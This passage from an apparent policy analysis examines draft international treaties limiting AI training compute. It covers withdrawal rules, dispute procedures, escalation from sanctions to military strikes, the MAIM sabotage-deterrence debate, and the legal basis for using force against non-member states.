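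Severe consequences for withdrawing discourage countries from leaving, but they also give a government that has decided to leave a reason to keep its chips and expel the inspectors without notice. Finke warns that members with too little freedom to leave are more likely to cheat. The other members could make an orderly exit more attractive by buying the departing country's chips.

### Settling a dispute

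Both drafts give an accused government five days to explain itself, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. But in five days, 100,000 H100-equivalents could do about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 17 times the training ceiling.

If the council then finds a violation, it can order more monitoring, require the country to give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend force. The drafts differ mainly in who makes these decisions.

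| Decision | MIRI draft | Book draft treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a member broke the rules | The United States and China must agree | A majority of the 15-member council |
| Whether a use of force was justified | The United States and China must agree | A majority of the council, which reports to all members |
| Supervision of a departing country's chips | The technical body and officials from council members | The international agency |

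Under the MIRI draft, neither the United States nor China could be found in violation unless it voted for that finding itself. If either withdrew, it would also have a vote on where its own chips went. A final text should take away a government's vote in both cases.

The 2023 treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, leaves disputes to negotiation or other peaceful means. It also requires governments to report suspected dangerous AI development to the UN Security Council, where a permanent member could veto action against itself.

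Its emergency plans may be more useful. Each government would regularly test its ability to stop a training run or cut off access to a dangerous model. The later treaties could use such plans to shut down suspect chips while a dispute continued. If the suspicion proved wrong, the accuser could compensate the owner, which would discourage governments from making false accusations.

### From sanctions to force

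Article XII of both drafts covers what they call "Protective Actions", measures to stop anyone from developing superintelligence. Together with the dispute procedure, it creates a ladder of responses:

- consultation, followed by an investigation and a ruling
- trade sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council
- cyberattacks on the project and seizure of its chips
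- military strikes on hardware or data centres

Members should use force only as a last resort, but they may skip the earlier steps in an emergency. Any member with "credible evidence" can act without the council's approval. As soon as security allows, it must publish its reasons, targets and conditions for stopping. It may not use the action to take territory or overthrow a government. Other members promise not to retaliate, and the council reviews the action afterwards.

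Sanctions take too long to stop a training run that lasts days or weeks. They can still deter a violation beforehand or stop a country from adding chips afterwards. UN sanctions have not made North Korea give up its nuclear weapons, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel that monitored the sanctions.

The Iran nuclear deal had a better enforcement mechanism, because any participant could bring back UN sanctions within about 30 days and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto this. Britain, France and Germany used it in 2025, although Russia and China refused to recognise the result. An AI treaty could likewise make sanctions automatic unless the Security Council voted to stop them.

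Scher and colleagues cite several attacks on weapons programmes as precedents for using force. One is Stuxnet, the computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly used against Iran's centrifuges. It probably destroyed about 1,000, which Iran soon replaced. Another is the Israeli and American bombing of Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and for months inspectors could not verify where its most highly enriched uranium was.

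Destroying AI chips might cause a longer delay than destroying Iran's centrifuges, since Iran builds its own centrifuges but most countries cannot make advanced chips. China can make some, so the delay there would probably be shorter. An attack would not eliminate a finished model if someone had already copied it elsewhere.

The rule on when members may use force needs to be more precise. The book draft treaty presumes that any unauthorised training above its limits is an attempt to create superintelligence. A company that slightly exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore expose its country to attack, even though people may legally keep using more powerful models trained before the treaty. The requirement that force be "proportionate" ought to prevent this, but the government considering an attack is the first to judge what is proportionate. A second, much higher compute threshold for military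 action would leave that government less room for error or abuse.

### The case for threatened sabotage

Governments might threaten one another's AI projects even without a treaty. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that a rival with superintelligence would be an unacceptable threat, because it might dominate every other country if it could control the system and might endanger everyone if it could not. They conclude that each great power would sabotage a rival's project before it succeeded, and that none would try to build superintelligence because they would all expect this.

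Hendrycks and colleagues describe a form of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The name recalls the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM states threaten to act before a rival has the dangerous system, rather than to retaliate after an attack. The response would begin with espionage and covert sabotage, continue with open cyberattacks and reach physical attacks only as a last resort. To make the arrangement more stable, they propose that governments explain these steps to each other, build data centres in remote places and allow inspections. They doubt that a treaty would hold without a credible threat behind it.

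*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) proposes treating fully automated AI research as grounds for sabotage. It also argues that deterrence could lead to an agreement, because governments have little reason to open their data centres until refusing looks worse.

Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. In the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue that a country that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope to succeed.

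The greater worry is escalation. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Neither would know when to attack, because superintelligence will probably emerge through many small steps. Each would watch the other for signs of a breakthrough and might start a war over a misunderstanding. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that a rival's progress is harder to observe than mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) requires.

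Better security could make AI projects so hard to sabotage that only the threat of missile attack would remain, a situation *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes as dangerously unstable. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a stable arrangement requires each side to have enough information about the other's project and enough ability to disrupt it.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a race to superintelligence would create these dangers anyway. They argue that early, limited sabotage would warn a rival before anyone considered a military attack, and that deterrence can work without an exact threshold. Even a rival that carried on would have to spend money on protection instead of research.

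This is a fair defence against the charge that MAIM creates the rivalry, but a declared policy of sabotage gives both sides a new reason to hide their data centres. Mazarr's alternative is for the two countries to promise not to attack each other's AI projects, but he would also conceal, disperse and harden AI infrastructure in case the promise failed. Concealment under either policy would make it much harder for treaty inspectors to keep a complete register of chips.

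A treaty would solve some of MAIM's problems by setting an agreed limit and sending inspectors to check it. The threat of sabotage might make governments take the limit seriously. Between nuclear powers, however, only threats to take the lower steps on MAIM's escalation ladder are credible, and those may not stop a government that has already decided to race.

### Force against countries outside the treaty

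Under the book's draft treaty, countries that never join would face trade restrictions from the start. Members would refuse them AI chips and would need the agency's permission to sell them any other chip made with a 28-nanometre process or better. This includes many ordinary chips for phones and computers, so staying out could be expensive even for a country with no interest in AI.

The legal basis for attacking a non-member is much weaker than the basis for refusing to trade with it. A treaty binds only countries that accept it, so a non-member that trained a model above the ceiling would not be violating the treaty. The UN Charter prohibits force unless the Security Council authorises it or a country is defending itself against an armed attack. The MIRI draft invokes the right of self-defence and claims that self-defence may require pre-emptive action against superintelligence.

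Many lawyers accept force against an attack that is about to happen, but far fewer accept it against a danger that might develop later. In 1981 Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor, claiming that Iraq meant to use it to build weapons. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that seeking dominance through superintelligence could itself count as an act of war. They concede that most people don't yet see it that way, but expect opinion to change as governments recognise the danger.

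Members cannot settle the question among themselves, because the Charter takes priority over other treaties. Their promise not to treat an attack as aggression would not bind the country under attack. Members can more plausibly consent in advance to force against themselves. The African Union's founding treaty, for example, lets the Union intervene in a member state in cases of genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity. But its members decide this collectively, whereas the AI drafts would let one government decide alone. A country that had withdrawn could also argue that its consent had ended.

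The Security Council offers a sounder legal route. In 2004 it required all UN members, including those that had not joined the relevant treaties, to keep weapons of mass destruction from terrorists and other non-state groups. It could impose a compute limit in the same way and specify how members may respond to violations. The United States and China could seek such a resolution before their treaty took effect. Each of the five permanent members could still veto action against itself.

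Military force would be useful in only a few cases. Members could deal with most small countries by refusing to sell them chips, while attacking a nuclear power could itself cause a catastrophe. That leaves countries without nuclear weapons that already have a large stock of chips, are training a dangerous model and have not responded to sanctions. Even then, members would need stronger evidence than a suspicious building, because an attack might persuade other governments to hide their own data centres.
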